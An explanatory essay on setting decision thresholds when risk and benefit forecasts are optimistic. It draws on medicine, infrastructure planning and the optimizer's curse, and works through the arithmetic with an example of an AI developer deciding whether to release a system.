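# Setting decision thresholds when safety forecasts are known to be optimistic

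## What a decision threshold is and what optimistic forecasts do to it

A decision threshold is the value a forecast must meet for a decision to be yes. Companies apply one when they approve an investment only above a certain expected return, and AI developers apply one, more or less explicitly, when they decide whether a new system is safe enough to release. The rule depends on accurate forecasts, but the people who make them often hope for a yes, and they tend to underestimate costs and risks and overestimate benefits. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for officials who appraise public spending, calls this optimism bias, which it defines as a demonstrated, systematic tendency to be over-optimistic about the key assumptions in an appraisal. A decision-maker who knows about this tendency has to decide what to do about the forecast.

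The threshold itself follows from the stakes. Suppose a developer is considering the release of an AI system. If it releases the system and nothing goes wrong, the gain is 1 unit. If a serious incident follows, the loss is 99 units. Holding the system back yields 0. Write p for the chance of a serious incident. The average result of releasing is then

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p

which is above zero only when p is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. More generally, with a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is G/(G + L). A loss of 9 would put it at 10%, a loss of 999 at 0.1%. How safe the system actually is plays no part in this calculation. That comes in only through the forecast of p.

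Medicine has used the same arithmetic for half a century. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought it into clinical practice in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If "treat" is replaced with "hold the system back", with B = 99 and H = 1, the formula gives the same 1% threshold. It also explains why doctors are right to require different levels of certainty for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria even when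 it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

A single number can leave out things that matter. The UK government tells its officials not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a fixed value, since the ratio omits anything that couldn't be priced. The release example assumes that the 1 and the 99 account for everything that matters, priced or not, which is a large assumption in any real case.

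The rule also needs calibrated forecasts. Of the releases that forecasters give a 1% chance of an incident, about one in a hundred should have an incident. A score that only ranks systems from safer to riskier is not enough. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes this point about statistical classifiers.

Suppose the developer's safety team forecasts a 0.5% chance of a serious incident. This is below the 1% threshold, so the developer releases the system, expecting an average gain of half a unit. But if incidents follow such forecasts three times as often as the team states, the true chance is 1.5%, and the average result is a loss of half a unit. Over a thousand such releases, the developer would expect 5 incidents and a net gain of 500 units, but would actually have about 15 incidents and a net loss of about 500 units.

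The same optimism doesn't change many other decisions. A system with a stated risk of 0.2% has a true risk of 0.6%, which is still below the 1% threshold, so it should be released. A system with a stated risk of 1.2% should be held back on either figure. When true risks are three times the stated ones, all the wrong decisions involve stated risks between about 0.33% and 1%, so the harm from optimism depends on how many of a developer's systems fall in that range.

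### Bias, noise and caution

Biased forecasts err mostly in one direction, while noisy forecasts err in both. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compared forecast with actual traffic for 208 rail and road projects in 14 countries. Nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and actual passenger traffic averaged 51.4% below forecast. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. The rail forecasts were therefore biased, and the road forecasts were mostly noisy. Road costs, however, ran 20.4% over budget on average in a companion set of 258 projects, so unbiased forecasts of one quantity are weak evidence that forecasts of another are unbiased.

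In the release example, a noisy but unbiased safety team will sometimes report 0.5% for a system whose risk is 1.5%, and sometimes 1.5% for a system whose risk is 0.5%. The developer then releases some systems it should have held back and holds back some it should have released. An optimistic team causes only wrong releases. Averaging the estimates of several teams reduces the noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Telling bias from noise requires a record of many outcomes, because either could explain a single miss.

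Caution is a preference, and a decision-maker can be cautious even when the forecasts are exactly right. A cautious developer may hold back a system whose true risk is 0.7%, giving up an average gain of 0.3 units, because it minds the possible loss more than it values the gain. To include this preference in the threshold, Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harms of a treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds them. Similarly, a developer that counts the loss from an incident double lowers its threshold to 1/(1 + 198), or about 0.5%, without changing the forecast.

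A cautious threshold does not correct an optimistic forecast. The developer with the 0.5% threshold still releases a system with a stated risk of 0.4%, and if the correction factor (the multiple by which harm has exceeded the stated risk) is 3, the true risk is 1.2%. That is too high even for someone with no special dislike of losses. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) treats excessive caution and optimism as separate biases with opposing effects. Planners are too optimistic because they anchor on their plans, and too timid because they judge each gamble by itself and overlook how risks average out over many. The argument about timidity is weaker when one loss is big enough to end the series. An organisation can have both biases at once, and they may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel in the right amount. In the UK government, officials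 adjust their estimates for optimism bias, and decision-makers separately consider their appetite for risk when they weigh the results.

### Where the optimism comes from

Optimism has three sources: honest misjudgement, an interest in approval, and selection.

Psychologists have studied honest misjudgement most closely. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, named the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, or what it will cost, despite long experience of earlier projects that overran. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, give the everyday example of an academic who carries home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish all the work in it, but has never got past the first job or two.

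Kahneman and Tversky attribute optimistic forecasts to planners focusing on the case in front of them and neglecting how similar cases turned out. A building opens on time only if there is no late delivery, no strike and no freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, and people fail to see how the small chances add up. Ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one. A safety estimate has the same structure, since any one of many possible failures is enough to cause an incident.

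Buehler and colleagues measured the planning fallacy in 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average. Those who finished within the study period took an average of 55.5 days, and another four had still not finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and more than half missed that date too.

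Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer tended to take longer. The forecasts were informative despite their bias, which is a reason to correct them rather than discard them. Asking students for the worst case reduced the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The typical miss was 23.2 days for worst-case forecasts and 22.6 days for best estimates.

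Wanting approval biases forecasts in a different way. A builder who wants a kitchen job has a reason to quote a low price and make up the difference on extras. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the same pattern in public tenders, where the winner is typically the bidder who most underestimates the true cost if bidders can expect compensation later. The underestimate can be deliberate, but it need not be. One project manager in a British interview study said that decent consultants reject the obviously bad projects, but that many have an incentive to keep doubtful ones going.

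Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, whereas road agencies typically receive a block of money to divide up, so a rail promoter gains more from an optimistic forecast. Consistent with this, in a study of 234 projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, respondents named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

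Selection can make forecasts optimistic even when no forecaster is overconfident or self-interested. Suppose a homeowner collects estimates from five honest builders, each as likely to guess too high as too low, and picks the lowest. That estimate is probably too low, so the final bill will probably be higher. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in formal decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In practice, it combines with self-interest. Flyvbjerg points out that when promoters compete on inflated figures, the projects that look best on paper are, other things being equal, those with the most inflated figures.

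Researchers disagree about how much of the record honest optimism explains and how much self-interest explains. Flyvbjerg rejects honest optimism as the main cause in infrastructure because cost estimates did not improve over the 70 years his data cover, and he doubts that a whole profession would keep fooling itself for that long. He adds that the experiments on planning mostly used simple, non-professional tasks. However, Kahneman and Tversky observed that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it, and Buehler and colleagues found that people blame their past failures on temporary outside causes, which would explain why they learn so little from experience. The contrast between rail and road favours self-interest, but it is not a clean test because road projects are also more common and their planners get more practice.

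The 2009 paper, which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, is more conciliatory and probably more useful. It treats the two explanations as complementary and says that which one dominates depends on feedback and incentives. Weather forecasters learn quickly whether they were right and have no reason to distort their forecasts, which are close to unbiased. Small entrepreneurs have their own money at stake, so they have little to gain from deceiving anyone, yet a third of them regard success as certain in a field where more than 80% fail. Computer game companies get plenty of practice but still announce release dates they will miss, to discourage people from buying a competitor's game.

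Forecasts of rare harms are hard to check because the harms seldom occur. A team that forecasts a 0.5% chance of an incident per release when the true chance is 1.5% still has a 47% chance of seeing no incident in fifty independent releases. If the forecast were correct, that chance would be 78%. Fifty releases without an incident are therefore only weak evidence about which figure is correct, and an honest team could remain too optimistic for years.

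### Matching the remedy to the source

Kahneman and Tversky compared systematic error to astigmatism and concluded that the correction should fit the diagnosis. An honest forecaster wants to be right, so better statistics about past cases can help her. A forecaster with an interest in approval can use the same statistics to argue that her project is an exception, which is why Flyvbjerg turns to accountability and incentives in such cases. When the optimism comes from selection among options, there may be no error in any forecaster's method to fix, so whoever compares the options and chooses one has to allow for it.

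A decision-maker facing an optimistic forecast can either correct the forecast or tighten the threshold. To correct the forecast, the developer multiplies the stated 0.5% by 3, gets 1.5%, and holds the system back under the 1% rule. This is a simple form of recalibration, which replaces a stated forecast with the frequency with which such forecasts have come true. To tighten the threshold, the developer keeps the stated forecast but releases only systems with a stated risk below, for instance, 0.3%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of machine-learning methods for making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, covers both options for statistical classifiers. An engineer can repair poorly calibrated probabilities, or keep them and learn a decision rule that works better with them.

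Either way, the forecaster's own judgment is a poor guide to how large the adjustment should be. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people who add an allowance for slippage rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate.

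## Correcting the forecast and moving the threshold

Under fairly general conditions, correcting the forecast and tightening the threshold lead to the same decisions, which is easiest to see with some notation.

Let q be the stated forecast and t the decision threshold. The recalibration function g(q) is how often harm has followed forecasts of size q. If harm followed 30 of a safety team's 2,000 forecasts of 0.5%, then g(0.5%) is 1.5%. A constant correction factor of 3 gives g(q) = 3q, but g can take any shape the record supports, since a team might be accurate about large risks and far too optimistic about small ones.

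A developer who corrects the forecast releases a system if g(q) is below t. Suppose g is increasing, so that a higher stated risk always goes with a higher actual risk. Then g has an inverse, g⁻¹, which turns an actual frequency back into the stated forecast that goes with it, and

g(q) < t exactly when q < g⁻¹(t)

With a factor of 3 and a threshold of 1%, the left side is 3q < 1% and the right side is q < 0.33%. A system with a stated risk of 0.3% passes both tests, and one with a stated risk of 0.4% fails both.

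Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove this for programs that assign a probability to each case, and also prove that no rule based on the stated forecast alone does better on average than recalibrating it and applying the original threshold. They say the two methods take the same amount of work because both require an estimate of g. That is slightly too strong, since a developer with a single threshold only needs to know where g crosses it. A corrected forecast is more useful when several decisions with different thresholds depend on the same forecast.

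The equivalence is algebraic, but using it for real decisions takes three further assumptions. The record has to apply to the next system, which it may not if the system is of a new kind or the forecasters have changed their habits. The values assigned to the gain and the loss have to be right. The developer also has to care only about average results. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that almost all the research on calibration and decisions makes this last assumption.

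### Which errors are costly

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive the loss from acting on an uncorrected forecast. In the release example, the loss is 100 × |g(q) − t| if the correction would have changed the decision, and zero otherwise.

A general score of a forecaster's calibration is therefore a poor guide to how much a correction would help. Perez-Lebel and colleagues checked this with six pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. The usual measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the benefit of recalibrating, while an estimate built from the cost formula predicted it well (r² = 0.88). AI releases supply far fewer outcomes than hate-speech detection does, so a safety team with a short record would do best to concentrate on forecasts near the threshold, as Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) propose for medical risk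 scores in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*.

The direction of the error matters too. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of decisions that depend on the weather, gives the example of frost protection, where a forecast biased towards missing frosts leads to larger losses than one biased towards needless protection. In the release example, a team that understates risks threefold can lead the developer to release a system whose stated risk is just under 1% but whose actual risk is just under 3%, losing almost 2 units. A team that overstates risks threefold can at worst lead the developer to hold back a system with an actual risk of about 0.33%, which forgoes 0.67 units.

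An optimistic forecast can be worse than having no forecast. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, a paper on medical prediction, explains how systematically underestimating risk can leave patients worse off than if doctors had ignored the predictions and treated everyone. Similarly, a developer who relies on optimistic safety forecasts can do worse than if they had never released anything.

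### Correcting twice

Applying both remedies is a mistake because it corrects for the same optimism twice. Suppose the safety team learns that its forecasts have been too low and starts multiplying them by 3. The board that approves releases has learned the same thing and has cut its threshold to 0.33%. A system now passes only if the team's original forecast was below 0.11%, which corresponds to an actual risk below 0.33%. The developer therefore rejects systems with an actual risk of 0.4%, even though each would have brought an average gain of 0.6 units. It is acting as if an incident caused a loss of 299 units instead of 99.

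The mistake is easy to make because a threshold has two distinct roles (Rothblum and Yona, 2022, *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*). It turns forecasts into decisions, and it expresses how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. A board member who finds "0.33%" in a policy document could read it as a judgment about how bad an incident would be, or as a 1% threshold already adjusted for optimism. On the first reading, correcting the forecast as well would seem fully justified. The developer can avoid the confusion by recording the stated forecast, the correction and the unadjusted threshold as separate numbers.

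A double correction errs on the side of caution, which some people may welcome, but it does so by an arbitrary amount. With a correction factor of 10, correcting twice would limit actual risk to 0.1%, even though an incident would be no worse than before. A developer who wants more caution should choose how much and include it in the loss.

### When one threshold is not enough

The equivalence assumes that the same function g applies to every forecast compared with the threshold. Suppose a developer receives forecasts from two teams, one whose forecasts are accurate and one whose forecasts must be multiplied by 3. If the developer applies a 1% threshold to both, it releases systems from the optimistic team that it should hold back. If it applies 0.33% to both, it holds back systems from the accurate team that it should release. Any threshold in between leads to some of both mistakes. The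 developer can avoid this by correcting each team's forecasts by that team's own factor and then applying the 1% threshold to all of them.

Pooling the two records would not help. If the teams make equally many forecasts of each size, the pooled factor is 2, which is wrong for both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise with groups that nobody has identified. Forecasts can be calibrated on average but overconfident for some subgroups and underconfident for others, and no choice of threshold fixes that. The damage tends to be greatest when the corrected forecast is close to the threshold. In their experiments, elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one, but methods that used more information about each case did better.

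Rothblum and Yona predicted deaths within six months of a traumatic brain injury, using data on 2,159 patients. The model's inputs did not include whether a patient had suffered from a lack of oxygen before or at admission. Its predictions were much less well calibrated for patients who had, and at some thresholds using the model for them was worse than not using it.

The adjustment also has to take the same form as the bias. If forecasts understate risk by a factor of 3, the threshold has to be divided by 3, and subtracting a fixed margin works only at one threshold. Subtracting 0.67 percentage points correctly lowers a 1% threshold to 0.33%. For a milder kind of incident, with a loss of 9 units and a threshold of 10%, the same margin lowers the threshold to 9.3% when it should be 3.3%. A system with a stated risk of 9% then passes, although its actual risk is 27% and releasing it loses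 1.7 units on average. For a more serious incident with a threshold of 0.5%, the margin would push the threshold below zero and block every release, including those with stated risks below 0.17%, which should go ahead.

Multiplying a probability by a constant can give an impossible result when the risk is high, since three times 40% is 120%. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes this problem. Multiplying the odds avoids it. A 40% risk is odds of 2 to 3, and tripling those odds gives 2 to 1, or 67%. For risks around 1%, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

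Suppose a team describes every system's risk as "very low", and incidents follow 1% of its releases. Then g is 1% for every system, and the developer can only release all of them or none. If half the systems actually have a risk of 0.2% and half have a risk of 1.8%, releasing them all brings an average of zero, while releasing only the safer half would bring 0.8 units per release. No correction can recover this gain, because the team's forecasts are the same for every system. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) distinguishes the information in a person's judgment from the person's distorted use of the probability scale. Recalibration corrects the distortion without changing the information.

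The function g might not be increasing. For example, an extremely low forecast might usually mean that the tests failed to reveal what the system can do, so that a stated 0.01% is more dangerous than a stated 0.2%. The developer should then release only systems whose stated risk falls within a band. *Too good to be true* (2016) reaches this conclusion for settings where a hidden fault can make evidence look overwhelmingly consistent, and recommends both a lower and an upper limit on how convincing the evidence may be. The developer can still correct each forecast and compare g(q) with 1%, but moving a single threshold does not work in this case.

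### An uncertain correction factor

Records seldom give an exact correction factor. Suppose the developer thinks the factor is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The average result of a release is 1 − 100p, so the threshold depends on the average risk, which is half of q plus half of 10q, or 5.5q. The stated threshold is therefore 1%/5.5, or about 0.18%. Using the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1 × 10) or about 3.2, would put it at 0.32%, which is too lenient.

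For example, if a system has a stated risk of 0.25% and the factor is 1, releasing it gains 0.75 units on average. If the factor is 10, the actual risk is 2.5% and releasing it loses 1.5 units on average. The average of the two results is a loss of about 0.38 units, but the system would still be released if the forecast were corrected by the geometric mean of the two factors.

More uncertainty makes the threshold stricter even when the middle of the range stays the same. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.32 or 32, the geometric mean is still 3.2, but the average is about 16 and the stated threshold falls to 0.06%. The high end of the range largely determines the average, and therefore the threshold, but it is usually where the developer has the least evidence.

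This makes it valuable to find out which factor is correct before deciding. With a stated risk of 0.25%, a developer who could learn the factor would release the system if the factor were 1 and hold it back if the factor were 10. That is worth about 0.38 units on average, while holding the system back without knowing the factor is worth zero.

The same unknown factor may also apply to every forecast a team makes. Over a thousand releases at a stated risk of 0.18%, the developer would see either about 2 incidents and a gain of about 820 units, or about 18 incidents and a similar loss. The average is zero, so a developer who cares only about averages would be indifferent. Most developers presumably would not be, which gives them a reason to set the threshold below 0.18%.

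Sometimes a developer knows roughly how large the errors can be but not whether the forecasts are too high or too low. For this case, Rothblum and Yona derive the threshold that minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best threshold in hindsight. If forecasts may be off by up to 1 percentage point in either direction, a 1% threshold stays at 1%. If they may be off by up to 1.5 points, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A system with a stated risk of 0.5% could then have an actual risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, so releasing it could lose up to 1 unit on average, and holding it back could forgo up to 1 unit. At 2 points the threshold reaches zero, and the developer releases nothing with a stated risk above zero.

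This method can be too cautious. When Rothblum and Yona applied it to the brain-injury data using the largest calibration error anywhere on the scale, it often made decisions worse. The largest errors were among high-risk patients, where data were scarce, but the method changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the predictions were useful. The method also ignores the direction of the bias, so a developer who knows its forecasts are optimistic should prefer a correction factor.

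Kiyani and colleagues study policies between fully trusting a forecast and ignoring it. Their decision-maker prepares for the worst outcome consistent with whatever guarantee the forecast has. If the forecast is fully calibrated, this means acting on it as it stands. If it has no guarantee, this means choosing the action with the least bad worst case, which in the release example is to hold the system back. They also show that a guarantee weaker than full calibration, tailored to the decision at hand, is enough to make trusting the forecast the best policy.

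### Overstated benefits

Optimism about benefits changes the threshold itself, because the gain G enters the formula G/(G + L). If developers typically realise only 60% of the benefits they forecast, correcting for this lowers the gain from 1 unit to 0.6, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.6/(0.6 + 99), or about 0.6%.

Cutting the gain G by 40% cuts the odds at the threshold by 40%, because the threshold t satisfies t/(1 − t) = G/L, where L is the loss. The threshold itself falls by almost exactly 40% here only because the loss is so much larger than the gain. When both are 1 unit, the same cut lowers the threshold from 50% to 37.5%, not 30%.

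This haircut and a correction for understated risk address different errors, so a developer can apply both without correcting twice. With a 40% haircut and a correction factor of 3, the stated threshold is about 0.2%.

The haircut should apply to the forecast benefit, however, not to G, which is the gain after costs. Suppose the 1-unit gain is 5 units of revenue minus 4 units of cost. Taking 40% off the revenue leaves 3 units, which is less than the cost, so the developer should not release the system even if it is perfectly safe. When the margin between benefits and costs is thin, optimism about benefits can matter more than optimism about risk.

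### The chance that the safety argument is unsound

A correction factor changes a stated risk in proportion, so a stated risk of zero stays zero. That is a poor description of one important kind of error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the harm and A for "the argument is sound", they set out the full risk as

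P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The stated forecast is only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is unsound, and a 30% chance of a serious incident if it is. The last term is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, so in the earlier notation g(q) = 0.95q + 1.5%. This function is increasing, but even a stated forecast of zero leaves the risk at 1.5%, so no threshold on the stated forecast can keep the risk to 1%.

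The effect is largest when the stated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme, real case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Whatever the actual risk was, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning was far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

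Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flawed arguments are common. They cite a model-based estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They were experts who knew the stakes, and using the most pessimistic inputs to the same model would not have corrected the error.

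Uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that a moderate risk is lower than stated, as Ord and colleagues accept, but when the stated risk is close to zero there is almost no room below it. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a good way to estimate P(X | not A), as they acknowledge. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, contained a gap that went unnoticed for the first five years of operation. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The result in the example therefore depends heavily on the 30% figure. If it were 10%, the last term would be 0.5% and a system could pass.

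The 5% is easier to defend. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, which they thought would be very hard to reach. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold, and they note that using several different arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence.

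Since a lower stated forecast can't help, the developer needs evidence that reduces the last term. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first could do this. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the last term falls from 1.5% to 0.075%. If half the flaws that would defeat the first argument would also defeat the second, the last term falls only to 0.75%.

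Another option is to limit the harm if the main argument is wrong. Strigini (2025) observes that regulators of safety-critical systems like to see support for a modest claim, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, even when the developer claims 10⁻⁷. The extra support would be superfluous if the stronger claim were certain, but it limits the risk if that claim fails.

Experience of safe operation can also help. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats 95% confidence in a system as a 5% chance that it contains critical faults, then updates that chance after failure-free testing. Suppose an unsound safety argument would lead to an incident in 30% of trials, and a sound one almost never. One uneventful trial lowers the chance that the argument is unsound from 5% to about 3.6%, and a second lowers it to about 2.5%. The chance per trial of an incident caused by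 an unsound argument is then about 0.75%. The trials have to be realistic enough to reveal a flaw and contained enough that an incident does little damage, and these requirements conflict.

The formula can also correct for the same problem twice. If the developer estimates g from a long record of outcomes, the record already includes the incidents that unsound arguments caused, and adding the last term would count them again. The formula is most useful when the record is too short to include such incidents, or when the new system differs so much from earlier ones that their record is weak evidence about it.

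## How choosing the best-looking option creates optimism

A decision-maker who takes the option with the best estimate should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. For example, a homeowner who hires the cheapest of five honest builders should expect the job to cost more than the builder estimated.

Their simplest example has three options, each truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of her estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. Although the errors average zero across all the estimates, an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

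More options make the problem worse. With 30 equally good options, the highest estimate averages about 2 standard deviations above the true value, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a system, each with an actual risk of 1.5%, and its safety team's estimates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A single version would appear to meet the 1% threshold 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten would 82% of the time. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.7%.

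The optimizer's curse is milder when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler spaced the true values of three options evenly and varied the gap between them. An error in their simulation made the disappointments they reported too small, and they later published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment as first printed | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
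|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three options have true values of 0, 1 and 2, the one with the highest estimate looks worth about 2.22 on average but is worth only about 1.68, because 27% of the time it isn't the best option. The figures first printed match what you get by comparing the highest estimate with the best option's true value of 2, which leaves out the loss from choosing a worse option.

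Software that learns from data has the same problem. *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) criticises a popular way of evaluating a new policy by fitting a model to past data and using it to infer what would have happened under the policy. If the same model helped to choose the policy, its errors tend to favour that policy. The paper’s case study is refugee matching.

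A second estimate of the chosen option removes the bias if its errors are unrelated to those in the first. For the developer with ten versions, a second estimate of the chosen one would average 1.5% again. This works only if the developer accepts the second estimate. If it moves on to the next-best version whenever the second estimate is bad, it is selecting on luck again.

### Shrinking the estimates

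When a second estimate isn't available, Smith and Winkler recommend combining the first with a prior, meaning what the decision-maker believed about options of this kind before seeing any estimates. They describe the result as "disciplined skepticism". If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the correction is

corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m)

where m is the average value of such options. The weight w is V/(V + N), where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the true values and N is the variance of the errors, or noise. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

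Suppose similar options are worth 90 on average and one is estimated at 120. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, w is 1/2 and the corrected estimate is 105. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, w is 1/10 and the corrected estimate is 93. In Smith and Winkler's first example the true values don't vary at all, so w is 0 and all three estimates shrink to 0, the correct value.

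The formula doesn't include the number of options. Comparing 30 options instead of 3 leads to more disappointment because the winning estimate tends to be further from the average, but shrinkage already reduces such estimates by more. A decision-maker with the right prior therefore doesn't need to adjust further for the number of options compared.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, so it matters only if the winner also has to meet a threshold. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option wins. Suppose the options' true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 8 whose noise has a standard deviation of 5 shrinks to 6.4, while an estimate of 20 whose noise has a standard deviation of 20 shrinks to 4. The first option is therefore the better choice, even though its original estimate is less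 than half as high.

Shrinkage corrects for optimism, as the recalibration function g does, but it relies on assumptions about V and N instead of a record of outcomes. Applying both to the same forecast would correct it twice.

### A higher threshold for new options

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, applied the same reasoning to a choice between something new and carrying on as before. A manager knows from experience that the status quo is worth s. A member of staff reports an estimate y for a new option, and the manager should accept it only if the corrected estimate is at least s:

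m + w × (y − m) ≥ s

Replacing w with V/(V + N) and solving for y gives the threshold

y* = s + (N/V) × (s − m)

In Rasmusen's main case, the status quo is worth 100, new options are worth 90 on average, and the standard deviations of their true values and of the estimation noise are both 15. N/V is therefore 1 and the threshold is 110, so an option that looks 10% better than the status quo is worth the same on average. If the noise's standard deviation falls to 5, N/V is 25/225 and the threshold drops to about 101. If it rises to 40, the threshold is about 171, and only about 3% of new options would pass.

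Raising the threshold from 100 to 110 increases the manager's average gain per option considered from 0.6 to almost 1, even though he accepts only 17% of new options instead of 32%. The gain rises because the additional options he turns down are worth less, on average, than what he already has.

The result holds only if the manager knows the value of the status quo and the status quo is better than a new option picked at random. If he had only an equally noisy estimate of the status quo, he would have to shrink that too, and would no longer have a reason to set a higher threshold. If the average new option is worth 110, the formula gives a threshold of 90, so he should accept an option that looks somewhat worse than what he has. Rasmusen adds that a manager in this position would do better to take an untested option, worth 110 on average, than a tested one that looks worse than 110. The threshold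 of 90 is therefore useful only when no other new option is available.

In the release example, holding the system back is a status quo with a known value of 0. Whether selection should make the developer more cautious depends on what its typical system is like. If releasing a typical system untested would do more harm than good, the developer should discount a favourable safety estimate. If nearly all its systems are safe, an alarming estimate is probably partly noise, and by the same logic the developer should be more lenient. The numbers don't carry over directly, however, because Rasmusen's proof assumes symmetric distributions with a single peak. He gives a counterexample with a skewed distribution, and the value of releasing AI systems is probably very skewed, with many small gains and a few large losses.

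Improving the status quo can raise the threshold by more than the improvement itself. In the main case, raising the status quo value s from 100 to 105 raises the threshold from 110 to 120. Rasmusen concludes that successful firms should be the most sceptical of new ideas. But he notes that a firm may do well to lean towards trying them if it can quickly learn what an option is worth and reverse the decision.

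A manager who rejects an option that looks worth 109 may be correcting for optimism, which an outsider could mistake for fear of risk. Rasmusen calculates that risk aversion alone would explain a threshold of about 110 only if the manager demanded roughly four times the stock market's reward for bearing risk. When new options vary more in true value, Rasmusen's threshold falls, whereas a risk-averse manager's rises.

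Even a manager who uses the right threshold should expect the options he accepts to turn out worse than they looked. In the main case, they look worth 121 on average and turn out to be worth 106, which is still better than the status quo. A 2013 working paper calls this *The Satisficer's Curse*, after the economists' term for someone who accepts anything good enough. It happens even when options aren't compared with each other, because overestimated options are more likely to pass the threshold.

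The evidence Rasmusen cites is mixed. Gerhard Pohl and a colleague compared the World Bank's forecast returns on its projects with later estimates. The forecasts rose from an average of 17% in 1968 to 29% in 1980, while the later estimates averaged 16% and showed no such trend. Selection can explain a gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew. Rasmusen suggests that pressure from an executive who wanted more lending may have contributed. Beardsley and Mansfield (1978) studied 57 new products and processes at one large company and found 26 optimistic forecasts, 25 pessimistic ones and 6 that were about right. Selection should have produced a larger share of optimistic forecasts, although the fast growth of the 1960s may have hidden the effect.

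### Testing until something passes

A developer can also select among test results for a single system. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 10% of unsafe versions. If the developer may repeat the test, and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe version passes at least one of five attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

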